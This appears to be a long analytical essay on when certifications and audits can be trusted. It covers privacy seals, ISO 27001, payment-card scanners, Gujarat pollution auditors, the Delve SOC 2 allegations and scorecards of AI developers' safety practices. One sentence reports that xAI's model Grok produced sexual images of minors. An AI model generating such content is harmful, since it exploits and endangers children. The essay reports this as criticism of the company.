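### A seal that marked out the worse websites

Certified organisations can also be less trustworthy than uncertified ones. In the early years of online shopping, TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked about half a million of the most visited sites against data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor gave each site a new email address and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs each site offered, using separate virtual computers, and looked for spyware.

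| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

For TRUSTe, the ratio of the odds that a site was untrustworthy is

(50 ÷ 874) ÷ (13,148 ÷ 515,309) ≈ 2.2

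An untrustworthy site was about 2.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to carry the seal (a likelihood ratio of about 0.45 in favor of trustworthiness). A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal, although almost 95% of sites with the seal were trustworthy.

Edelman attributes this to *adverse selection*, in which less trustworthy sites seek a cheap badge more eagerly than trustworthy ones. Suppose a seal costs a website $5,000 a year. A bank that customers already trust gains little from it, but a site that sells its visitors' addresses might earn $50,000 from the extra sign-ups. In Spence's model, a signal works because it is harder or more expensive for the less trustworthy to obtain, but this seal costs both sites the same and is worth more to the less trustworthy one.

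TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. It required sites to disclose how they used personal data, but set no limit on how many emails they could send. One certified site, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts and passed on visitors' email addresses. A single test address given to the site received 485 emails a week. TRUSTe said that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 had required a member to change anything.

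The TRUSTe seal may have been a better sign of trustworthiness at first. Edelman found that none of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. (The table's 5.4% is higher because it covers only members among the most visited sites.) He judged the early members by their later behaviour, so the trend is approximate. It is consistent with reputable companies giving the seal its good name and dubious ones then taking advantage of it.

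BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, had stricter rules. Applicants had to belong to a local branch, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and meet about three dozen privacy requirements. Only 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about 7 expected at the rate for other sites. That difference is not statistically significant, because chance alone would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time. The strict rules also limited how many sites BBBOnLine certified. It had a backlog of applicants, reported only 631 certificates, and later closed the programme to newcomers.

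TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. It also said that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. TRUSTe blamed a database error for listing one of the sites that Edelman had criticised, and said that two others had left the programme. Edelman answered in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that those two had kept their seals for at least 8 and 13 months, and that some of the wrongly listed sites had been on the public list for 17 months or more.

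Edelman also disclosed that he sat on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, which offered its own website ratings and stood to gain if people lost faith in seals. That is a reason to want someone else to repeat the work with other data. But the tests were automatic, and the result held when he adjusted for traffic and type of site. It also held among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

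TRUSTe was right that SiteAdvisor measured something other than compliance with TRUSTe's rules, but few visitors would have known that the seal did not cover spyware. TRUSTe also claimed that every site had to improve before it got a seal. If so, certification may have improved each site, even though certified sites as a group remained worse than uncertified ones. A regulator might then want to keep the seal, although shoppers should not rely on it.

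A "responsible AI" seal could have the same problem if developers earned it mainly by describing their own practices, because those with the most to hide would gain the most from it.

### ISO 27001 and the wrong outcome

Much of the research on ISO 27001 measures financial effects. Malliouris and Simpson (2019), in *The stock market impact of information security investments*, studied *abnormal returns*, the part of a share's price movement that the wider market does not explain. Over the six trading days around an ISO 27001 certification, shares fell by an average of 1.2%. Around a Cyber Essentials certification, they rose by 1.1%, but this shrank to 0.3% when the influence of extreme cases was limited, and some tests found no significant effect. Deane and colleagues, in *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value*, studied 111 public announcements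 of ISO 27001 certification by US companies and found that shares rose, by 0.72% over two days in one comparison.

Neither result shows whether certified companies suffer fewer breaches. Investors may think the standard costs too much even if it works. Malliouris and Simpson suggest that investors like Cyber Essentials because some British government contracts require it. If so, a certificate could raise a company's profits without preventing any attacks.

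Two other studies also did not measure breaches. Podrecca (2023), in *ISO/IEC 27001*, notes continuing doubts about whether security standards are effective, but tests the standard's effect on the financial performance of 143 US companies. Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen (2026), in *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard*, examined the websites of 97 Finnish technology firms to see how the 35 certified firms advertised their certification.

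A study of Norwegian electricity grid operators offers more direct evidence because it looked at their technical security. According to a summary from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, ISO 27001 had a positive effect for small operators, an unclear effect for medium-sized ones and a negative effect for large ones. This is a guess, but small operators may have had to fix basic gaps to meet the standard, while large ones may have moved skilled staff from security work to paperwork. The finding covers only one industry in one country.

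PECB, a company that sells certification, published an article headlined *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014 2015*. That result would not be surprising even if the certificate did nothing to prevent breaches. If 5% of large companies held one and breaches struck companies at random, there would be about a 60% chance that none of the ten largest breaches hit a certified company.

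### Payment-card scanners and planted flaws

Card companies require shops that take card payments to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Online shops can hire a firm to scan their websites for weaknesses and certify them. This technical check is more specific than a management standard.

In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019) tested whether the scanners used for certification work. They built an online shop with known security flaws and paid scanning firms to examine it. They started each scanner on the same flawed site and fixed only as much as it took to pass, so any remaining flaw was one the scanner had missed or tolerated. None of the six scanners fully followed the industry's own guidelines, and they certified shops that still had major vulnerabilities.

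The researchers then wrote their own scanner and ran it on 1,203 real shopping websites. They found that 86% had at least one violation that should have kept them from passing. A violation may never lead to a breach, because attackers may not notice it. But if most shops would fail a proper scan, a certificate from a poor scanner does little to distinguish safe shops from unsafe ones.

Card terminals had a similar problem. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson's *Thinking Inside the Box* demonstrates cheap, practical attacks on two widely used models that had passed certification.

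### Specific controls or good management

The schemes differ in what they check, who checks it and how hard they are to pass, so their results are difficult to compare directly.

| Scheme | What it checks | Who checks | How hard it is to pass | What researchers or insurers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Controls that support the company's own commitments | An accounting firm | Depends partly on the commitments the company chose | Apparently nothing on breaches |
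| Cyber Essentials | Five technical controls | The organisation, with outside review; outside testers for Plus | Holders mostly find it easy | 92% fewer insurance claims, without adjustment for self-selection |
| TRUSTe seal | Privacy disclosures and choices | Mainly the website itself | 12% of applicants failed | More spam and spyware than at other sites |
| BBBOnLine seal | About three dozen privacy rules and a complaints record | Better Business Bureau staff | Slow, with few members | Less spam and spyware, but not significantly |
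| ISO 27001 | The process for managing information security | An outside certification body | A long list of controls, with repeat audits | Conflicting share-price reactions; mixed effects on technical security in Norway |
| PCI DSS scan | Weaknesses in a shop's website | A scanning firm | Shops with major flaws passed | Planted flaws that scanners missed |

A short list of technical controls may predict breaches better than a general management process, because attackers exploit technical weaknesses. Compass IT Compliance's *What the 2026 Verizon DBIR Means for Your SOC 2 Compliance Program* (2026) summarises the telecoms company Verizon's annual report on breaches. Attackers most often got in by exploiting software vulnerabilities, which accounted for 31% of breaches, and organisations took a median of 43 days to fully fix a critical one. A company whose policy allows 60 days for such a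 fix can follow the policy and still be exposed for two months. By contrast, Cafcass, a public body that advises English family courts and holds a Cyber Essentials certificate, told Pye Tait Consulting that it now applies security updates within 14 days.

The best evidence on technical controls comes from an official Israeli survey. Gandal, Moore and colleagues analysed 993 firms that knew about government security guidance issued in 2017 (*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*). Firms with more security controls were more likely to report an incident, by about 2 percentage points for each extra control. Firms often add controls after an attack, and firms that expect attacks add more of them, so this result does not mean that controls attract hackers.

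To get around this, the researchers used an *instrumental variable*, a factor that affects how many controls a firm has but should not otherwise affect incidents. Their instrument was whether a firm said it had fully implemented the 2017 guidance, since such firms had probably added controls before the year in question. The relationship then reversed. For large firms with high revenues, online sales and cloud services, having all six basic controls cut the estimated chance of an incident from 80% to 42%. The six controls were strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor login, protection against malicious software, encryption, and software that its maker still supports.

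That effect is large but uncertain. The estimate was significant only at the 9% level, and a 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of about 81 percentage points to a rise of about 5. The estimate is also reliable only if firms that followed the guidance differed from the others only in their controls. They may also have trained staff better or reacted faster to warnings, in which case some of the effect attributed to the controls came from those differences. And because an "incident" included failed attempts, a firm that watched its network closely might have reported more incidents.

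Gandal and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which researchers could predict later breaches from signs anyone could see from outside, such as badly configured networks and spam coming from a company's computers. This suggests a buyer can learn something useful about a supplier's security without relying on a certificate. Gandal and colleagues do not estimate the effect of any single control or compare controls with management processes.

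In the payment-card tests, a precise list of technical criteria did not help when the scanners missed what was on it. The case for specific controls is therefore promising but unproven, and it depends on someone checking them properly. The leading AI developers all have SOC 2 reports, so a hospital choosing between them would probably learn more by asking how quickly each fixes critical flaws and how many people can access the model weights, provided that someone can verify the answers.

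### The data that insurers could provide

Cyber insurers could answer much of this from their own records. For each policyholder, they would need to know its certificates and when it got them, its controls, the result of an outside scan at the start of the policy, and every later breach, including those too small to claim for. Researchers could then compare companies with similar scans to see whether a SOC 2 report, an ISO 27001 certificate or a particular control still predicted fewer breaches. Researchers with access to full SOC 2 reports could also check whether companies with more exceptions had more breaches. If so, the number of exceptions would help predict breaches even if a clean opinion did not, much as doctors' exam scores predicted patients' deaths.

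The insurer behind the 92% figure could start by publishing the number of claims and comparing claims from holders of the basic certificate with those from holders of Cyber Essentials Plus. About a third of the organisations certified in the year to June 2026 went on to get Plus, so there should be enough of both to compare. If Plus holders made far fewer claims than similar organisations with the basic certificate, independent testing would look worth its cost, although more careful organisations may be more likely to choose Plus.

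To deal with self-selection, the government could offer free certification and help with the controls to randomly chosen small firms, then compare their breaches over a year with those of small firms not chosen. Suppose 5% of such firms normally have a serious breach each year. If certification prevented 92% of those breaches, a trial with about 250 firms in each group would have a good chance of detecting the effect, assuming every firm offered a certificate earned one. If it prevented only half, the trial would need about 900 firms in each group, which is still few for a scheme that issues more than 46,000 certificates a year.

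## When can a certifier be believed?

A certificate with sensible criteria is still unreliable if the examination behind it is poor. The payment-card scanners that Rahaman, Wang and Yao tested had a precise list of flaws to look for, yet they passed shops that had those flaws. The scanning firms are paid by the shops they examine. Many other certifiers have the same conflict of interest, including the accounting firms that write SOC 2 reports for AI developers.

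The client of an examiner in this position learns the verdict at once and can hire someone else next year, while outsiders who rely on the verdict may never find out that it was wrong. As an invented example, suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from a client and would keep the client for five more years by passing it. A false pass has a 1% chance of being discovered, which would cost the auditor $20 million in other business. Failing the client then costs the auditor $1 million, while falsely passing it costs $200,000 on average. A developer tempted to skip a round of tests faces the same kind of calculation.

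An auditor can become lenient without being bribed, because clients who fail tend to go elsewhere, as drivers did in Hubbard's study of emissions inspections.

### What sellers and buyers use certificates for

*Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) gives a reason to hesitate over one obvious remedy, having buyers hire the examiner. In its model, sellers use certification to signal quality, while buyers use it to inspect.

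Suppose a careful product is worth $100 to a buyer and costs $70 to make, while a careless one is worth $20 and costs nothing. If half of all products are careful, a buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $60, so careful sellers leave the market. Now suppose sellers can pay an honest certifier $10 to reveal their product's quality. A careful seller buys the certificate and charges $100, but a careless seller doesn't, because the certifier would reveal that the product is worth only $20. Buyers can therefore infer that a product without a certificate is careless.

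If only buyers can pay for certification, a careless seller can charge a high price and hope that nobody checks. If every buyer checked, no careless seller would try this, and checking would be a waste of money. Buyers therefore check only some of the time, and some careless sellers get away with it. The certifier also sells most inspections when buyers are most unsure, so it has a reason to set a price that keeps them unsure. Stahl and Strausz conclude that certification at the seller's request is usually better, though buyers' certification may do more good if a subsidy brings its price below cost.

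This is a respectable argument for letting AI developers commission their own audits. If honest audits were affordable, outsiders could learn something from a developer's refusal to commission one. But Stahl and Strausz assume that the certifier tells the truth, and deliberately leave out the possibility that a client corrupts it. They also point out that a low-quality seller would want to bribe the certifier regardless of who ordered the certificate. Their model shows what seller-paid certification could achieve if something else kept the certifier honest.

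One practical safeguard is for the certifier to obtain products the way customers do. Stiftung Warentest, a German consumer-testing organisation with state funding, used to order products directly from manufacturers. It began buying them off the shelf after it noticed that manufacturers were manipulating the test items. An AI auditor could similarly test a model through ordinary customer accounts, as well as testing the version the developer supplies. But the auditor still needs the developer's cooperation to examine stored weights or a model that the company keeps for its own use.

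### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to keep an examiner honest comes from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires plants that could pollute heavily to have a yearly environmental audit. The plants chose and paid their auditors, whose reports went to the state's pollution regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. For two years, a randomly chosen 233 of 473 plants had their audits under new rules, while the rest carried on as before. The new rules changed several things at once:

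- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not choose a lenient one.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, which was high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Independent technical staff revisited some plants, without warning the auditors which ones, and measured the same pollutants again. The researchers called these visits *back-checks*.
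- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-check readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) in the air. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, as you would expect if some auditors were choosing a passing number instead of measuring.

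A pass was therefore almost no evidence that a plant was within the limit. If the auditors failed only plants that exceeded it, 52 of every 59 violators passed. A pass then had a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 and raised the chance that a plant was within the limit from 41% to 44%.

The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. If that reduction applied equally to particulates, a pass would have a likelihood ratio of about 5.7 and would raise the chance that a plant was within the limit from 41% to 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

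Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, roughly enough to move the median plant to the 42nd percentile. The worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it received accurate readings, made the largest cuts. An honest certifier can therefore make the companies it examines safer, at least when someone with power acts on its reports.

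The auditors worked under random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these measures. The accuracy bonus came a year later, but its effect is also hard to measure because every auditor under the new rules became eligible at the same time. A reformer who adopted only the cheapest measure could not tell from this experiment how well it would work alone.

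### Inspecting the auditors

Companies in the United States still pay their own financial auditors, but the PCAOB has inspected the auditors' work since the early 2000s. Liu's evidence that better audits prevent data breaches comes partly from these inspections. The computer systems behind a company's accounts often hold or connect to data about customers and employees. An auditor who finds that former staff can still log in to the payroll system may prompt the company to check its other systems.

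A well-run company might choose a good auditor and also have good security, so Liu used the fact that the PCAOB first inspected different auditors in different years. Liu compared clients of auditors that had just had their first inspection with clients of auditors still waiting for theirs. The study also followed each company while it kept the same auditor, so companies moving to better auditors would not distort the result.

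The estimate comes from difference-in-differences, the method Kwon and Johnson used for hospitals. In a 2023 draft of the study, Liu found that inspection made a breach 0.4 percentage points less likely in a given year, a reduction of about 20%. Regulators told Liu that the PCAOB does not consider breaches when it selects auditors to inspect.

The evidence is suggestive but not strong. The estimate was significant only at the 10% level and came mainly from small audit firms. Breaches also started to fall in the period before the inspections. Liu attributes this to companies strengthening their controls in anticipation, which is plausible, but the risk at those companies may already have been falling.

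In a second test, Liu looked at auditors who had a client suffer a breach. Their other clients in different states became 0.7 percentage points less likely to have one, a reduction of about 40%, though this took at least two years to appear. When Liu allowed for different yearly changes in each state, the estimated effect grew but was no longer statistically significant. Companies also reported more weaknesses in their controls after another of their auditor's clients had a breach. This is some evidence that the auditors were looking harder, and that breaches had not just become better hidden.

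If the effect is real, it is encouraging for audits paid for by the company being audited. The PCAOB only made it more likely that someone competent would check the auditors' work, and companies still paid their own auditors.

### The allegations against Delve

When a company holds a SOC 2 report, its customers usually don't see the auditor's work or any inspection of it. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, of exploiting this.

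Delve had an impressive pedigree. Its founders left MIT in 2023 to build the company, and the start-up accelerator Y Combinator backed it. The investment firm Insight Partners led a $32 million funding round in 2025. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), Delve reached a valuation of $300 million, and Forbes put the founders on its 2026 list of notable people under 30.

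In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) writes as an employee of a former Delve customer and says they worked with people at other customers. The article alleges that Delve supplied false evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. It also alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions and that audit firms signed them with little or no independent checking.

Much of the argument rests on leaked draft reports. By DeepDelver's count, 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained the same sentence about security software. All 259 Type 2 reports stated that the client had made no significant changes to key people or their responsibilities during the period, so the auditor could not test the control for announcing such changes. Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had described its systems.

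Identical sentences are weak evidence by themselves, because compliance software uses templates. The identical test results are harder to explain. Even if each client had a 98% chance of making no such changes, the chance that all 259 made none would be about 1 in 190. If the files are genuine, somebody probably copied those results. But the files were drafts, so the copying does not prove that auditors signed the final reports without checking them.

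Delve denies the central accusation. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve says it is an automation platform and does not issue compliance reports. According to TechInformed, the company says that only independent licensed auditors issue the final reports and opinions, and that customers can bring their own auditor. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the posts a mix of "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context", The Tech reported. One of the audit firms in the allegations has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate.

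Some facts are undisputed. In an email to customers that DeepDelver reproduces, Kaushik confirmed that human error had made public a document with links to draft audit reports, but insisted that this did not affect the validity of any customer's report. He later apologised in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, writing that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve removed some audit firms from its network, stopped any automation that interacted with audits, and offered customers free re-audits. These steps suggest that the earlier arrangements had real problems, but they are not an admission of fraud.

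Y Combinator and Delve also "parted ways", in the words of a Delve founder. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator* reports that Insight Partners deleted posts about its investment and then restored the main one.

The AICPA says it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it does not name. It promises to act against members who broke professional standards and to help state regulators deal with unlicensed firms. The announcement contains no findings, so the allegation of fabricated evidence remains unproven.

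The backers' names still seem to have reassured customers, although investors judge a company's growth prospects, which don't show whether its customers' audits are sound. DeepDelver's company had doubts, but reasoned that Delve must be doing something right if well-known start-ups used it, and those start-ups may have reasoned the same way.

DeepDelver also admits that the company knowingly adopted inaccurate security policies and kept quiet while using them to win business. Some of its customers never looked at the report. Others asked for the evidence behind it, such as penetration test results, which DeepDelver says the company could not provide. If so, buyers who used the report to decide what to ask learned more than those who accepted it instead of checking.

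### When software brings the clients

Accountants were worried about this market before the allegations. In February 2026, the Journal of Accountancy article *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* reported warnings that the push for fast, high-volume SOC reports might reduce the reports' quality and objectivity.

Compliance software can make the conflict of interest worse. An auditor with 300 clients can survive losing one, but if a single software vendor referred all 300, the auditor could lose its whole business by gaining a reputation for strictness. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* identifies such dependence as a threat to independence. It also warns against vendors setting the auditor's fee, imposing fixed deadlines or sitting in on the auditor's discussions with clients.

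A very low price is another warning sign. DeepDelver reports paying $6,000, enough for 20 hours of work at $300 an hour, for a package that was supposed to include SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test.

Accounting firms that perform these examinations have to let other accountants review samples of their work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes guidance from May 2026, which cautions that reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a reviewer suspects a problem, the guidance suggests comparing about five files from different partners and looking for identical risk assessments, sample sizes or tests. A copied file can look competent when read alone. Kreps was right that uniform procedures make a lapse easier to spot, but uniform findings about very different companies can mean that the firm didn't examine each one properly.

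### Why the LiteLLM attack proves little

Days after the first allegations, attackers planted malware in LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to many AI models. The malware stole login details from the systems it reached. Apostol reports in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* that LiteLLM had obtained SOC 2 and ISO 27001 attestations through Delve. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, links the attack to a breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting start-up. Meta then halted its work with Mercor.

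LiteLLM was the victim of a *supply-chain attack*, in which criminals reach a company through software it trusts, though many people took the attack as confirmation that the certificates were false. According to TechInformed, attackers used stolen credentials on March 19 to publish malicious versions of Trivy, a program that checks other software for security weaknesses. In its *Security Update*, LiteLLM said it believes the attack came through Trivy, which it ran as part of its own security checks. The attackers may then have taken over an employee's account and used it to publish infected versions of LiteLLM.

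A careful company could easily have been running Trivy too. If careful and careless companies were equally likely to use it and equally exposed when they did, the attack is no evidence about LiteLLM's other controls. *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026) notes that SOC 2 is supposed to cover policies on outside software, but that malware can still get through. A clean audit opinion offers reasonable assurance about a past period, so one later break-in doesn't contradict it.

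The attack would be evidence against the certificate if LiteLLM had lacked a control that its report described. Customers who used LiteLLM's official packaged version escaped the attack because that version accepted only preset versions of other software. An examiner could check whether LiteLLM had promised similar protection for its own security tools and provided it. If so, LiteLLM's certificate could be accurate even if every allegation about Delve's other customers were true.

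### Conditions for a credible AI auditor

The evidence from Gujarat and the PCAOB suggests several conditions under which outsiders can reasonably believe a certifier. Published reviews of AI developers meet some of them.

| Condition | Why it matters | Position in AI |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company neither chooses nor pays the auditor | It removes the reward for leniency | METR took no payment for its autumn review of Anthropic, but needed Anthropic's permission |
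| Someone checks the auditor's work | False reports become likely to come to light | Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body |
| The auditor can fail the company | A pass means little if almost everyone gets one | METR called some of Anthropic's evidence inadequate, but its reviews were voluntary |
| False reports and failed audits both have consequences | Auditors have a reason to be honest, and companies to improve | Mainly damage to reputation |
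| The scope is public | Readers can see what nobody examined | METR publishes its questions and conclusions, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence |

Checking the auditor may be the most valuable of these when the audited company still pays for the audit. In the invented example at the start of this section, a false pass had a 1% chance of coming to light. If someone re-examined one audit in five and reliably caught false reports, that chance would rise to at least 20%. The auditor's expected cost of giving a false pass would then rise from $200,000 to at least $4 million, so it would do better to lose the client.

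A back-check is harder for AI than for a factory chimney, because there is no accepted measure of how safe a model is. But a second team could recount the people who can access the model weights, or rerun a sample of the tests on the same model version. An oversight body could also plant known flaws in a test system and see whether auditors find them, as Rahaman and colleagues did with their online shop. Any bonus should reward agreement with the back-check, as it did in Gujarat, because paying auditors for every flaw they report would give them a reason to exaggerate.

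When an auditor fails a developer, someone has to act on the result. Gujarat's regulator could punish plants that broke pollution limits, and the worst polluters responded. If an auditor publicly reports that a developer's safeguards are inadequate and the developer releases the model anyway, the report may inform customers without making anyone safer. A regulator, insurer or large customer would have to impose a consequence, such as delaying the release until the developer fixes the problem.

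### Who else could pay

The alternative with the best evidence is a common fund. Each developer would pay a levy, and an independent body would use the money to hire auditors and assign them by lottery. If ten developers each needed a $5 million audit every year, the fund would cost $50 million a year, less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue at its third-quarter rate. Running the lottery would be harder than raising the money. Gujarat had enough audit firms, but qualified AI auditors are scarce, so the body might have to exclude people with recent ties to the developer and then draw at random within each speciality.

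Insurers could also hire the auditors. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk may have to pay claims, so it has a reason to want an accurate audit. This incentive is strongest for ordinary losses that the policy covers. The insurer has less reason to examine the risk of a catastrophe whose costs would far exceed the policy's coverage. If insurers compete for developers' business, a strict insurer may also lose customers, as a strict auditor does.

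Governments could pay their own testers, as Britain and the United States already do. These testers do not need developers as clients, though they still depend on political support and, where access is voluntary, on developers' goodwill. A charity funded by donations, with no money from developers, may also soften its criticism if a developer could refuse it access next year. Independently funded evaluators therefore also need a right of access that a developer cannot withdraw because it dislikes a report.

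A developer could adopt part of this system before any law required it. It could pay the fee to an outside body in advance, let that body draw the auditor, and sign a contract guaranteeing that the auditor would have access and that the verdict would be published. A careless developer has more to fear from an auditor it cannot choose, so agreeing to these terms would be better evidence of care than hiring its own auditor.

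## Have AI developers' reputations and promises matched their conduct?

Until developers accept auditors they cannot choose, outsiders can at least compare the companies' promises with their conduct. Several groups of researchers have scored companies this way.

### Promises to governments

In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used a rubric to score each company's conduct from public information. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The top six scores, all at least 60%, went to the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body made up of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

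Several companies known for caring about safety did well, which is mildly encouraging for people who trust reputation. But much of the promises' wording was too vague to show what a company had to do to keep them, and nobody had set up a way to monitor progress. Two years later, it was still highly uncertain what the companies had done.

Companies' performance also varied with the kind of promise. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which companies did best on marking AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, and worst on securing model weights. Outsiders can look for a watermark but can't see who has access to the weights, and a sensible company keeps the details of its security private. The low score could therefore reflect either poor security or little public disclosure.

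At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for testing and controlling their most capable models.

Publishing a framework is the easiest of these promises to check, but eight of the twenty signatories had not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories it names: MiniMax, 01.ai and Zhipu (now Z.ai).

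The published frameworks do not make the other promises much easier to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of the frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawing on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. The scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural in such a young field. The more serious problem for outsiders is that many commitments were too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them.

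### The AI Safety Index

The best-known scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer edition, the institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3 on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on a scale where an A is worth 4 and a B is worth 3.

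The table gives the overall results and those for three of the six areas. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ | Yes |
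| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | No |

The ranking roughly matches the companies' reputations. The five companies that returned the survey also took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, or companies may have scored higher because they answered.

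xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition since the original for which it did not return the survey. Its silence was probably not the only reason, as reviewers also criticised it over reports that its model Grok had produced sexual images of minors.

Some of the 37 indicators measure openness directly. A company could do excellent safety work and still fail the indicators for answering the survey and for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

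The institute acknowledges that it could not verify the companies' claims and had to assume that their official reports were true. It could not assess how much they spend on protecting model weights, and it found it hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. The reviewers also knew which company they were grading, so a company's good reputation may have raised its grade. This is a concern because, in the hospital research, supervisors' ratings of doctors they knew failed to predict how patients fared.

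Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download their models and add their own safeguards. Such a penalty may explain part of Mistral's score, but not why the company has not published a safety framework.

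### What a transparency score measures

Researchers at Stanford and other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures what AI developers disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average was 40 out of 100, significantly lower than in the previous edition. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14 and shared no information about their models' risks or how they reduce those risks.

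The fall in the average partly reflects changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and added four companies. Without two of them, xAI and Midjourney, the average would have been about 45.

Anthropic's part in this index does not quite fit its reputation for openness. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted reports on their own models. The researchers had to compile reports for the other six, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. One of the evaluators, Kevin Klyman, joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores, and a colleague reviewed his contributions.

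Any scorecard based on public documents can rank companies wrongly. Suppose one lists 30 safety practices. A developer that follows 24 of them but publishes evidence of only 9, for fear of helping attackers, scores 30%. A developer that follows 15 and publishes evidence of them all scores 50%, even though it is doing less. The scores are still useful as a measure of how much reason each company has given outsiders to trust it.

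### How the safety frameworks changed

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Such frameworks attracted attention largely because companies pledged in them to stop if their models became too dangerous to handle. According to the Future of Life Institute, four leading developers have since weakened or dropped those pledges, although their frameworks have become more detailed in other ways.

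| Developer | What it added | What it weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk reports, a safety roadmap and outside review | A pledge to pause alone became a promise to consider pausing, depending on competitors |
| OpenAI | New safety requirements that could slow releases, announced by November 2026 | It may adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do |
| Google DeepMind | Coverage of manipulation, misaligned behaviour and internal deployment | Earlier commitments to pause no longer have any effect |
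| Meta | More detail on how it identifies risks | Earlier commitments to pause |

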